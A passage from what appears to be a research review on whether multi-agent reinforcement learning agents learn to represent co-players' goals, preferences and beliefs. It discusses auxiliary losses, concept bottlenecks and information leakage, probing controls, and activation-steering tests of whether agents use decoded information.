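Papoudakis and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss, which trains the network to match the agent's data with the partner's data from the same moment. It did worse than LIAM. Both agents' observations can show where the partner is standing, so the network can match them by position alone, much as CPC|A could apparently identify a room without representing the objects in it. They also trained the network to identify which of the ten policies the partner was using. This came close to LIAM in the colour game but failed in two others, where the policies were harder to tell apart.

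LIAM learns only an average over possible partners if the partner's actions don't affect what the agent observes. Its original version also assumes the partners have stopped learning. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) extends LIAM to teams whose agents all learn at the same time. This extension assumes the agents are all of the same kind, so there is even less reason to represent differences between them.

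### Motion and future reward

Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, had each agent predict the motion and future reward of everyone on its team. Leaving out some indices, the loss of their method, BEPAL, is

L = L_RL + λ Σ [ μ·(b − b̂)² + ν·(p − p̂)² ]

where b stands for the agents' true motion, p for the rewards they go on to collect, and the hats mark one agent's estimates. During training, a central controller that monitors all the agents supplies the true values.

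Huang and colleagues tested this in Google Research Football, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, and in a game where five predators search a map for a stationary prey. Agents could see only part of their surroundings but could send one another messages. The researchers then removed one or both predictions:

| What the agents predict | Football: success rate | Predators: steps to finish (limit 40) |
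|---|---|---|
| Motion and reward | 83.64% | 22.21 |
| Motion only | 72.97% | 24.52 |
| Reward only | 19.14% | 36.86 |
| Neither | 8.35% | 39.37 |

In football, motion prediction added about 65 percentage points and reward prediction added about 11. Each gain was about the same whether or not the agents also made the other prediction.

These effects are large, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from modelling teammates. The motion head also predicts the agent's own movements and, in the examples from the predator game, the location of the prey the predators are looking for. Removing motion prediction may therefore also remove a good deal of information unrelated to teammates. In football, agents earn a point only when their team scores, which happened in 8% of games without the extra losses. With so little reward to learn from, almost any informative loss might have helped, and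 the ablation doesn't include a loss that predicts something other than agents, such as the ball.

When an agent broadcasts, it sends its entire hidden state, so a teammate that correctly predicts the agent's motion may have read that motion from the message instead of inferring anything.

Predicting a teammate's future reward sounds closer to representing what the teammate wants. In football it isn't, because every attacker receives the same reward. If rᵢ is the agent's own reward and rⱼ is its teammate's, then rᵢ = rⱼ at every step, and so

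E[Σ rⱼ | h] = E[Σ rᵢ | h] = V(h)

The agent can give its own value estimate, which it already had to learn for reinforcement learning, as the answer for all three attackers and be as accurate as its hidden state allows. Huang and colleagues similarly explain that reward prediction helped less than motion prediction because it overlaps with what the value function learns anyway.

In the predator game, teammates' rewards differ because each predator loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the prey. One that still needs ten steps has a future reward of −0.5. But all the predators want the same prey, and only the time each needs to reach it varies. An agent can estimate that time from distance and obstacles.

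Even when co-players want different things, future reward would be an ambiguous label for what each one wants, because it also depends on what each can reach. An apple-lover next to a single apple and a berry-lover next to a single berry may both expect one point. A network would have to predict the same co-player's rewards in many different situations before representing that co-player's preferences became the natural way to do so.

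### The goal itself

The prediction target closest to what another agent wants comes from a building game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a simulated human build a house in a world based on Minecraft. Only the human can see the house plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Both players receive the same reward, which rises by 1 for each correct change to a block and falls by 1 for each incorrect one. This is an assistance game, in which the assistant shares the human's reward function but doesn't know it at the start.

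Reward alone ought to be enough here in principle, because the assistant's best action depends directly on what the human is trying to build. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the policy-gradient method that the Goal Cycle novices also used. They tested each assistant with houses it hadn't met in training:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human's building actions |
|---|---|---|
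| None | – | 200 |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| The same, with a loss for placing correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

The shared reward was noisy because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant settled on doing almost nothing. The novices in Goal Cycle gave up after one goal for much the same reason. An agent can therefore fail to learn to infer its partner's goal even when its reward depends on knowing that goal.

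AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. Its network has four heads, for the policy, the value function, the goal and the human's next action. Writing θ for the plan of the house and h for the history so far, the loss is

L = λ₁·KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂·(V − G)² − λ₃·log p̂(θ | h) + λ₄·KL(p̂ ‖ p̂_old) − λ₅·log p̂(a_human | h)

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term trains the policy to imitate the choices of a search procedure, and the second trains the value function to match G, the reward that followed. The third trains the network to predict the plan, the fourth stops the goal predictions from drifting towards whichever houses came up most recently, and the fifth trains the network to predict the human's action. The goal head gives a probability for each type of block at each location, so people can read its prediction as a blurry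 plan of the house.

To choose an action during training, the assistant searches ahead. It samples the human's responses from the action head and scores each step by its expected reward under the goal head:

R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, a_human, a_assistant; θ) · p̂(θ | h)

The assistant can use the predicted goal to decide which blocks to place. If it thinks a wall is 80% likely to continue to the left, adding the next block there gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, while placing a block with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 points on average.

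The goal-prediction loss apparently isn't enough without search during training. In an appendix, Laidlaw and colleagues added such a loss to PPO, and the best PPO assistant's contribution fell from 7.2% of the house to 2.8%. The contribution of the version with memory fell from about 0 to −1.1%, so it slightly hindered the building overall. The finished AssistanceZero assistant did just as well when it used only its policy head instead of searching, contributing 27.3%. Training on the search results had evidently taught the policy to act on evidence about the goal in the history.

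Predicting the human's actions wasn't enough either. In a separate comparison with a more realistic human model, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, then let it act on confident predictions. It built 2.3% of the house. Further training on demonstrations by a human assistant raised this to 2.9%, while AssistanceZero built 26.0%. The predictor may well have represented a lot about the house, but it had learned to act as a builder rather than to help one.

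The AssistanceZero assistant also worked with real people. Sixteen participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on demonstrations and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant sometimes removed the other misplaced ones by itself.

Its goal head still predicts a current target, not a lasting preference. The same simulated human builds a cottage in one episode and a tower in the next, and the assistant doesn't have to learn any taste that connects the two. The human also sees the plan throughout, so the human has no false belief like the shopper's about the berry stall. The assistant can treat what the human is building as what the human wants, apart from occasional mistakes.

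### Better scores and better representations

Nearly all of these studies judge their losses by how well the agents play, which is a poor guide to what a network represents. In the PPO experiment, for example, the agent built less of the house when trained with the goal-prediction loss. Its hidden state might have contained no information about the plan, or plenty that the policy never learned to use. A probe could have told these cases apart.

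An extra loss can also raise the score without teaching the network anything about other agents. Huang and colleagues found that agents with more accurate predictions also played better, with average correlations of 0.41 for motion and 0.55 for reward. But removing the reward prediction made less difference than removing the motion prediction. Anything that improves an agent's memory or perception would tend to improve both its predictions and its play.

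Bhoopchand and colleagues are the exception, since they probed the same kind of network with and without the loss. Papoudakis and colleagues trained a recurrent baseline agent on reward alone, and it also needed to work out its own colour to reach the right landmark, but they did not decode the colour from its hidden state. Doing so would have shown whether the modelling loss created the information or only made it more accurate.

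### Labels from inside the simulator

Each of these losses trains a prediction head on ground-truth labels, and most of those labels require access that an agent wouldn't have outside a simulator. A camera could record a co-player's position and many of its actions, but not the co-player's observations, which LIAM requires, or the finished plan in the builder's mind. For a lasting preference, there may be no record to use as a label, and people's descriptions of what they want are often incomplete or wrong.

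Privileged labels also limit what we can conclude from a successful probe. If researchers train a network to predict a fact and then decode that fact, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues did with position, they have mostly confirmed that training worked. To find out which objectives produce concepts of what other agents want, researchers need to decode something that wasn't in the labels. LIAM's summaries grouped partners by policy, which is the best evidence of this kind so far, though it is weak.

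A correct label can also be paired with unrealistic behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues knew which house each simulated human was building, so the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe never arose in training. But they still needed a human model to specify how a person with a given goal behaves. Of the eight models they compared, the two that chose actions mainly to maximise reward predicted real people's actions far worse than models that imitated people. Assistants trained with these two models also did worst when paired with the other human models. An assistant learns to infer goals from the behaviour it trains on, so it will misread people who behave differently.

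One way to need less privileged information is to use only the actions that an agent can see. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes this for agents like Dreamer that learn a model of their world. The model would divide its internal code into one part for the environment and another for the teammate:

zₜ = [zₜ(env), zₜ(team)]

The first part would rebuild the current observation, and the second would predict the teammate's next action. The agent could practise in imagination with many kinds of partner by sampling different values of the second part. Leroy-Stone presents this as a proposal and reports no results.

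The teammate code is supposed to capture character and intent, but the loss would measure only how well it predicts the next action. If all the training partners wanted the same thing, the code could end up representing their habits instead. The loss also wouldn't keep information about the teammate out of the environment code, which has to reconstruct a scene that often includes the teammate. If the partners wanted different things and the situations changed, the teammate code might come to represent preferences, for the same reason that a predictive loss should favour them in the fruit game.

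## Goal inference and labelled desires

A network trained to predict the behaviour of agents with different preferences can learn to represent those preferences without labels for them. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to watch agents in small grid worlds and predict what they would do. ToMnet takes no actions and earns no reward, so all of its training comes from predictive losses. The results therefore show what a network can learn from prediction, but not what an agent trained on reward would learn.

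### A map of preferences without names

The agents that ToMnet observed wanted different things because each had its own fixed rewards for four objects, usually with one worth far more than the rest. The objects were placed at random in an 11-by-11 grid with random walls. An episode ended when the agent reached an object and received that object's reward. Agents lost 0.01 points per step and planned the best route.

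One part of ToMnet, the character network f, turns each of an agent's past episodes τⱼ into a short list of numbers and adds up the lists:

e = Σⱼ f(τⱼ)

Another part receives e and a new grid and predicts the agent's next step, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. For agents with a limited view, a third part summarises what the agent has done in the current episode.

In one experiment, e consisted of only two numbers, and ToMnet saw a single step from each of up to ten past episodes. When Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted e for 100 agents, the agents separated by favourite object. They still separated when ToMnet was trained to predict only the next step, so the result didn't depend on training it to identify the object. Because the objects changed places between episodes, the result fits the argument that a predictive loss favours representing preferences rather than habits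 when situations vary.

This is a lasting preference, not just a current target, because ToMnet derives e from past episodes and uses it in a new one. However, the evidence is a plot, with no probe accuracy and no comparison to an untrained network. The agents in this experiment also saw the whole grid, so mistaken beliefs never affected which object they chose.

ToMnet's predictions about what an agent would choose next depended on how far the agent had walked to its last object, as well as which object it was. In another experiment, a fifth of the agents lost 0.5 points per step, so they mostly took whatever was closest. When an agent had walked a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere on a new grid. It predicted that an agent that had taken the nearest object would generally take something nearby again.

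The plot stopped being readable when the agents became more complex. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning with four different favourites and three kinds of limitation. Some were blind, some saw a small window but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. ToMnet trained poorly with two numbers per agent. Eight numbers were enough for training, but the researchers could hardly see any structure in them. They then added a penalty on how much information e carries:

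L = L_prediction + β·KL( q(e | past episodes) ‖ N(0, 1) )

Here q is the distribution that the network assigns to e, and N(0, 1) is a standard bell curve. The penalty pulls q towards the bell curve, so a number stays informative only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. With the penalty, four of the eight numbers carried no information, two separated the three kinds of agent, and two separated the favourite objects. For blind agents, the numbers for the favourite object stayed at their default values, because the agents' behaviour could not reveal their favourite.

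Adding the penalty made the agents' preferences easy for people to see. ToMnet probably represented them without the penalty too, and a linear probe might have found them, but the researchers only looked at plots.

ToMnet also predicted the behaviour of agents with false beliefs. Agents had to visit a marked square before taking their favourite object, and when they reached it, the objects changed places with probability 0.1. ToMnet's input showed every change, but the agents saw only the squares around them. If the change happened out of an agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would still head back to where it had last seen its favourite. It did so even when no objects had changed places during its training. To predict this, a network has to combine what the agent wants with what the agent has seen. The experiment didn't test whether ToMnet stores the two separately.

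*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes several successors to ToMnet, such as ToMnet+, which it credits with over 80% accuracy in predicting where an agent wants to go. But a network like ToMnet doesn't label the points on its map. The researchers behind ToMnet coloured the points with the true answers to see which group stood for which object. They left building ToMnet into an acting agent to future work.

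### Reading a goal with one's own policy

An acting agent already has names for some goals, namely its own. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this in games where each player has a hidden goal and the reward depends on both goals. In their method, Self Other-Modeling, the policy has one slot for the agent's own goal and one for the other player's:

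π(a | s, z_self, z_other)

To choose an action, the agent puts its own goal in the first slot and its current guess about the other player in the second. To improve the guess, it swaps the roles. It takes the other player's position, puts the guess in the first slot and its own goal in the second, and computes how probable the other player's last action would have been. It then adjusts the guess to make that action more probable:

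z_other ← z_other + η·∇ log π(a_other | s_other, z_other, z_self)

The gradient is with respect to the guess, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The agent usually makes ten adjustments per move. The guess settles on the goal that would best explain the other player's moves if the agent had made them itself.

During the game, a predictive loss adjusts only one input to the network, the agent's guess about the other agent's goal. The network's weights are trained after the episode, using only the agent's own reward. The guess is readable because it is encoded in the same way as the agent's own goal.

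One of the test games takes place on a grid with 12 coins, four in each of three colours. Each player has a colour and takes ten steps, and both receive the same reward at the end:

R = (coins of my colour)² + (coins of your colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

The counts include coins collected by either player. A player should therefore collect its partner's colour as well as its own, but first it has to find out which of the other two colours that is.

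Agents trained on reward alone collected mostly their own colour, and took as many coins of the harmful third colour as of their partner's. Two kinds of agent with an added loss for predicting the partner's next action did the same, even though they predicted it correctly about half the time. Agents with Self Other-Modeling collected significantly more of their partner's colour than of the third, though still less than of their own. Agents that received their partner's true colour as an input collected equal amounts of their own colour and their partner's.

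The agents correctly guessed their partner's colour in about 75% of coin games, counting a guess as right only if it stayed right until the end. The reward formula seems to be based on the two players having different colours, in which case random guessing would be right half the time.

The coin game meets most of the requirements for a test of reward-only training, because the partner has its own goal and the agent's reward depends on that goal. The result is discouraging for training on reward alone, but Raileanu and colleagues measured which coins the agents took and didn't probe their hidden states. The networks that predicted actions may well have represented the partner's colour without the policy learning to use it.

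In a competitive game about crafting recipes from scarce items, Self Other-Modeling agents won about 75–80% of the time against the three alternatives. The method helped less in a game where one player has to hold a door open for the other. In that game, an agent can interpret its partner's role only after learning to play that role itself.

The method assumes that the other player plans as the agent would. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't provide an assumption about rationality, and this is one way to supply it. The assumption was safe in these games because both players learned the same game in the same way, but it could mislead with a different partner. For example, an agent that always takes the nearest useful coin might misread a partner that leaves nearby coins for it. Raileanu and colleagues list such differences, and new partners, as future work.

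Goals in the coin game also last only one episode. Players get new colours each time, so an agent infers what its partner wants in that episode and has no reason to represent a longer-lasting preference.

### Labelled concepts in and around policies

Researchers can also name a network's units directly, by training them on labels. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the network, f, estimates a set of labelled variables ĉ from the observation, and the rest chooses an action from those estimates alone:

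ĉ = f(o),  a ~ π(a | ĉ)

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes policies like this for teams of agents. If two agents collide, people can check their concept estimates to see which agent misjudged its teammate's location. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), experts could also correct a wrong estimate while the agents were running, and the concepts made training more stable.

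According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), most work on concept bottlenecks assumes that concepts are easy to perceive. This assumption suits a teammate's location, which is easy to label, but fits poorly with what the teammate wants, which has to be inferred.

Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, applied labelled concepts to people's intentions. They used 75 recordings of people searching for victims in a damaged building in Minecraft, and trained an observer network to predict which room or victim each person would go to next. They made one layer readable with concept whitening, which removes the correlations between the layer's activations and then rotates them so that examples of each concept strongly activate one axis.

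Four of their ten concepts described the time on the clock, three described what was in view, and three described what the person knew about the mission, such as whether they knew what a beep near a victim meant. None described what the person wanted. Accuracy was 73.0% with no concepts and 84.0% with all ten. It fell to 69.2% without the three about knowledge, and to 41.2% with only the three about the view. These figures are rough because the test set contained only about 15 recordings, but they suggest that a poorly chosen set of concepts can make a network much less accurate than using none.

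*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) builds labelled beliefs into policies that also learn from reward. The game has two green agents, one red agent and two landmarks, one of which is the target. The green agents score by keeping one of themselves near the target and the red agent far from it. They observe a weighted sum of their distances to the target. The red agent tries to reach the target, but has to work out which landmark it is from how the green agents move.

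Each policy has a layer that predicts which landmark is the target and a reward coefficient for each agent. The full loss is

L = α·L_PPO + β·L_belief + γ·L_residual

where the first term trains the policy on reward, the second trains the belief layer on the true answers, and the third limits what the policy can learn from unlabelled activations.

Working out the target from the green agents' movements is a form of goal inference. But all the agents that go for a landmark want the same one, so the network can treat the target as a fact about the map. The coefficients differ between agents, but they determine how much each agent's distance counts in the team's reward, not which outcomes that agent prefers.

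The researchers then gave some agents extra reward for predicting the other agents' beliefs. Each agent makes this prediction by adding a learned correction to its own belief, so it also starts by assuming that others are like itself. The green team's average score was 1.89 without the belief layer, 2.21 with it, and 2.76 with both the layer and the extra reward. When the red agent received the extra reward instead, its score improved from −15.2 to −14.0. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't report how accurate the belief layers were.

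A more recent study in Overcooked uses named intentions to choose between policies. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained recurrent networks to predict a partner's intention from a list of 44, such as picking up an onion from a particular pile. The label at each moment is the next such action that the partner performs. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

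L = −Σᵢ [ cᵢ log ĉᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − ĉᵢ) ]

Here cᵢ is 1 for the action the partner performs next and 0 for the others, and ĉᵢ is the predicted probability. These labels assume that partners don't change their intended action before performing it.

One study grouped ten training partners by how well they could work with one another's teammates. It trained one specialist policy and one intention network per group, and another intention network on all the groups. During a game, the agent uses the specialist whose intention network agrees most closely with the one trained on all the groups. In six of seven kitchens, this agent did at least as well as a single policy trained with all ten partners. When agents could see only part of the kitchen, it did at least as well in all seven.

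The intentions here are subgoals a few steps ahead. The method hardly seems to need them, since the agents scored only slightly lower on average when the researchers replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic controls. Most of the benefit probably comes from recognising a partner's style of play.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues did give each partner something much closer to wants, in the form of random extra rewards or penalties for six kinds of event, such as picking up a plate or leaving an item on a counter. These six numbers stayed fixed while a partner trained, and they shaped its habits throughout the kitchen. A network trained to predict them would have had labels for lasting preferences, but the researchers used them only to make the partners differ.

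### Leakage in and around named units

A named unit can carry information unrelated to its name. Suppose a unit gives the probability that a shopper wants berries. The true answer is yes or no, which is at most 1 bit. A probability with two decimal places can take 101 values, so it can carry up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. The unit might be at 0.91 when the shopper is at the entrance and 0.94 when she is near the stalls. Both values would count as correct, and a later layer could use the difference to work out where she is. People would read the unit as a desire while the policy partly used it to track her position. Setting the unit to 1 would alter the policy's information about both her desire and her position.

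This is called leakage, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes it to using such soft values instead of yes-or-no answers. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that soft values carry much more information than the concepts themselves, even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. A policy may therefore rely heavily on a unit called "wants berries" without using information about the desire itself.

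*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind of leakage, about the task, with mutual information:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

The network's estimate of a concept, Ĉᵢ, leaks if it contains more information about the task's answer, Y, than the concept's true value, Cᵢ, does. An estimate can also leak information about other concepts, and information can bypass the named units through an unlabelled side channel.

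Accurate concepts can also leak, so checking accuracy isn't enough. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a more direct test. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then trains a simple classifier on only the least correlated ones. If the classifier predicts the answer better from the network's estimates of these concepts than from their true values, the estimates are leaking.

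Rounding every estimate to yes or no would leave little room for leakage within a unit. But it would also discard uncertainty, and an assistant that is only 60% sure what someone wants should often behave differently from one that is 99% sure.

Oguntola and colleagues left the agents' beliefs soft and used two other measures in the landmark game. One was to block the reward gradients from reaching the network that predicts the agent's own beliefs, so that reward can't train these units to carry extra information useful to the policy. They argue that any belief information the policy uses must then come from the agent's ability to infer the right answers. This seems too optimistic, because soft values can leak extra information even if nothing in training encourages it.

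Their second measure concerns the side channel. The policy also receives a residual Z, a compressed and unlabelled summary of the observation, because the named beliefs B alone may not be enough to play well. If Z also contained the beliefs, the policy could ignore the named units altogether. They therefore penalise an estimated upper bound on

I(B; Z) = KL( P(B, Z) ‖ P(B)·P(Z) )

which is zero only if the beliefs and the residual are independent.

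Requiring the residual to be independent of an agent's desire may be too strict. A shopper who wants berries is usually near the berry stall, so her position carries information about her desire. A fully independent residual couldn't include her position, even if a robot needed it to avoid bumping into her. Removing the residual isn't an easy solution either. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that restricting a network to its named concepts can make it much worse at its task.

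### Separate units for desire and belief

The pedestrian study by Doering and colleagues is the most complete attempt to label desires and separate them from beliefs. It uses 24 places, four in each of six categories such as getting food, studying and exercising. Each walker has preferences π over the places and beliefs b about which ones are open. All the places are actually open, so any belief that one is closed is false. For each walk, the walker samples a category according to its preferences, picks a place in that category that it believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest route there.

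The network receives ten past walks by the same walker, five recent ones and the current walk so far. Three encoders turn these into summaries z_past, z_recent and z_now. Two labelled heads then estimate the walker's desires and beliefs, and a third head predicts the destination:

π̂ = softmax(W₁ z_past)
b̂ = sigmoid(W₂ [z_past, z_recent])
destination = MLP([π̂, b̂, z_now])

The belief head compares past walks with recent ones. If a walker often used to visit a café but hasn't done so lately, the walker may believe the café is closed. This comparison can't reveal the belief of a shopper who has thought all along that the berry stall is shut, because her recent walks look like her earlier ones.

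The network trains on three losses, one each for the destination, the desires and the beliefs, with the belief loss weighted five times as heavily as the others. The destination head doesn't receive the summaries of past and recent walks directly, so any information it uses from them must pass through the named desires and beliefs.

To find out what the labels and the bottleneck each contribute, Doering and colleagues trained matched networks. One had the same three encoders but no labels for desires and beliefs. Another had the same labels and losses as the full network, but its destination head read the summaries directly. The table gives the share of destinations they predicted correctly when walkers had combinations of false beliefs that didn't occur in training:

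| Predictor | After half the walk | After the whole walk | Whole walk, new walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current walk only | 25.8% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| All walks, no labels | 26.3% | 41.3% | 41.5% |
| All walks, labels, no bottleneck | 28.5% | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| All walks, labels and bottleneck | 34.4% | 51.9% | 55.9% |
| Bayesian planner | 34.0% | 94.4% | 94.2% |

After the whole walk, the labels alone added about 2 percentage points and the bottleneck added another 8. The bottleneck may have helped because the training set had only 15 walkers and 2,040 walks, and a bottleneck leaves less room to memorise individual walkers.

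The figures for the whole walk look strange because the input by then includes the walker's arrival at the destination. The networks average over all the steps of a walk, which weakens the influence of the last one. The Bayesian planner, which has a built-in model of how walkers choose routes, doesn't have this problem. Predictions made halfway through the walk are a fairer test, and on those the network with the bottleneck did about as well as the planner.

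The bottleneck network's lead over the other labelled network isn't robust, however. In separate runs with five random seeds, it predicted only 19.6% of destinations correctly, while the network without the bottleneck predicted 25.3%. When the researchers made false beliefs more common, the two did about equally well. Doering and colleagues therefore don't claim that the bottleneck always improves prediction. Its main advantage is that people can edit the desires and beliefs and see what changes.

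The desire head learned its task fairly well. Its divergence from the true preferences fell from 0.69 to 0.22 during training. The belief head was much weaker. Its overall accuracy was 76.1%, which is lower than the roughly 86% it would have scored by always answering "open", because only about 13.5% of the entries in the belief lists were "closed".

A better measure is the F1 score for closed places, which combines the share of "closed" answers that are right with the share of closed places the head finds:

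F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The head scored 33.3%. Doering and colleagues compare this with a score of 0% for always answering "open". Always answering "closed" is a harder baseline to beat, with an F1 of about 24% (13.5% precision and 100% recall). The head detects false beliefs, but it beats this harder baseline by only about nine percentage points.

F1 rose to 52% when the simulation included more false beliefs. But closed places then made up about 30% of the entries, so always answering "closed" would score an F1 of about 46%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from closed places being easier to guess by chance.

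The F1 score peaked at 40.4% earlier in training, before the destination loss came to dominate. Because that loss also trains the desire and belief units, it can make them encode any information that helps predict the destination, even if that information doesn't match the units' names. The fall in F1 is consistent with such leakage, but the researchers attribute it to a trade-off between the losses and don't report a measure of leakage.

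### Editing a desire or a belief

To test the desire units, Doering and colleagues stopped each walk halfway and replaced the estimated desires with those typical of another category, changing nothing else. For a walker heading to class, for example, they could substitute the desires of someone looking for food.

Two kinds of replacement raised the predicted probability of the new category. The first, the average of the network's own estimates for walks in that category, raised it by about 0.15 for familiar walkers and 0.135 for new ones. The second, which put all the preference on the category's four places, raised it by about 0.34 for familiar walkers and 0.33 for new ones. Of the 30 possible swaps from one category to another, between 27 and 30 produced a significant shift in the expected direction, depending on the walkers and the kind of replacement.

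This shows that the destination head uses the desire units roughly as their names suggest. It could have relied instead on the unlabelled summary of the current walk that it also receives, which contains a good deal of information about where the walker is heading.

The belief units had much less influence. When the researchers marked a walker's destination as closed and the other places in its category as open, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only 0.015 for familiar walkers and 0.024 for new ones. Many of these walks came from the same few walkers, so the researchers averaged the results for each walker. The effect was still clear for new walkers (p = 0.0006) but borderline for familiar ones (p = 0.052). A network without a belief head predicted destinations about as well as the full one, so using beliefs would have done little to reduce the destination loss.

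A stricter test is whether the edited network predicts what a walker with the edited mind would do. Doering and colleagues made the same change in the simulator and let the walker choose again. The network's first choice matched the walker's new destination in 6–22% of cases, and the new destination was among its top five in 33–47%. The simulated choice and route are both partly random, so a perfect match isn't possible, but the top-five figures were clearly better than for shuffled destinations. Shifting a prediction in the right direction is evidently easier than predicting the new behaviour. Desire edits worked best in the simulation with more false beliefs.

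The study shows that a network can learn separate, editable units for desires and beliefs when it has labels for both. It provides little evidence about whether reward would produce them, since the network only observes. The simulated walkers each pursue one destination at a time, and their beliefs don't change during a walk. The list of possible desires is also fixed, so the network cannot represent a walker who wants to avoid crowds or meet a particular friend.

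There are no true labels for real people's desires. Doering and colleagues suggest using the places people visit as a substitute, and inferring their beliefs from how they change route after a public announcement of a service disruption. Visits alone would mislabel the shopper who thinks the berry stall is shut as an apple-lover, so where she walked after an announcement that it was open would be a better label.

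## Whether agents use what probes can read

Doering and colleagues could edit their network's desires because they had built named units for them. An agent trained on reward has no such units, so researchers have to use a probe to look for a desire. But a probe can succeed by reading information that never affects what the agent does.

Suppose a robot's hidden state has two numbers, h = (x, y), where x is evidence about what a shopper wants and y is the robot's distance from its charger. The robot scores each action a as uₐ·h and takes the one with the highest score. If the first number in every uₐ is zero, x doesn't affect which action the robot takes, but a probe with weights (1, 0) could still read the shopper's want from h. In a network with memory, x could also affect later hidden states, so it is unused only if those effects never change an action either.

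Agents' networks probably often contain information that doesn't affect their behaviour. Networks with random weights pass on much of their input, and an auxiliary loss can make a hidden state encode things the policy never learns to use. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) point out in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* that a decoder sits outside the path from observation to action. Its output shows that information is present, but not that behaviour depends on it.

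### Probes that work out the answer themselves

A probe can also succeed when the network has never computed the answer. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In the fruit game, a hidden state might simply store the partner's steps, and a probe could then find the favourite by counting the steps towards each fruit. Even a linear probe could do this if the fruits never moved, because counting is just addition. If the fruits swapped sides, the probe would have to combine each step with the layout at that moment, which a small neural network can do but a linear probe generally can't.

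Control tasks, such as Hewitt and Liang's random word labels, measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. The two researchers summarise the comparison as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

By this measure, the linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 26.0 points and the neural-network probe only 4.5. Shrinking the neural network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

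For agents, random labels can be assigned to co-players instead of words. In the cooking study, one could give each partner a random speed label, keep it the same across episodes, and train a second probe to predict these labels. If that probe did nearly as well as the original, recognising individual partners would explain most of the result.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to this method because the probe may not be solely responsible for a high control score. The representation itself may make random labels easy to learn. For example, a hidden state that clearly identified each cook would let even a weak probe memorise their labels. Low selectivity can therefore result from the network's representation. This matters less for the question of wants, since an agent that only recognises individuals doesn't have a general concept of what they want.

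Another control accounts for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models at successive points in their reasoning, and success is more likely at some points than at others. Its control shuffles the real labels among states at the same point, so a control probe can learn only how often each answer is correct at that point. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control. With shoppers, one could shuffle the wants among episodes in which the shopper stands on the same square and is heading for the same stall. A probe that beat this control would have to read more than her position and current target.

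### Changing the hidden state

No control task can show that the agent uses the information. For that, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. The usual procedure for a linear probe is:

1. Train the probe on the frozen agent and take its weights wₖ for the answer k that the agent should represent.
2. While the agent is running, add a multiple of these weights to its activations: g′ = g + αwₖ. This raises the probe's score for k by α‖wₖ‖².
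3. Let the agent carry on from the changed state and record what it does.
4. Repeat this with random vectors of the same length, to find out how often any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

Bush and colleagues tested whether their reward-trained Sokoban agent used the representations their probes could read. The probes decoded the agent's own plans, such as the direction from which it would next step onto a given square, or "never" if it would not. They built levels with a short route and a long one. At each step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. If the agent used these representations to plan, it should take the long route, which it normally avoids.

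In the last of the network's three layers, the edits made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors. For edits to the route of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Each percentage counts whole levels that the agent solved by the intended longer route, so the edits changed its behaviour and not just the output of another probe. The effects of the random vectors varied widely, so it is worth trying several.

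Even a successful edit doesn't show that the agent normally represents things in the edited form. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that different edits can have the same effect on behaviour, and asks whether a successful edit recreates an activation the model naturally uses. A large enough edit might put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary play.

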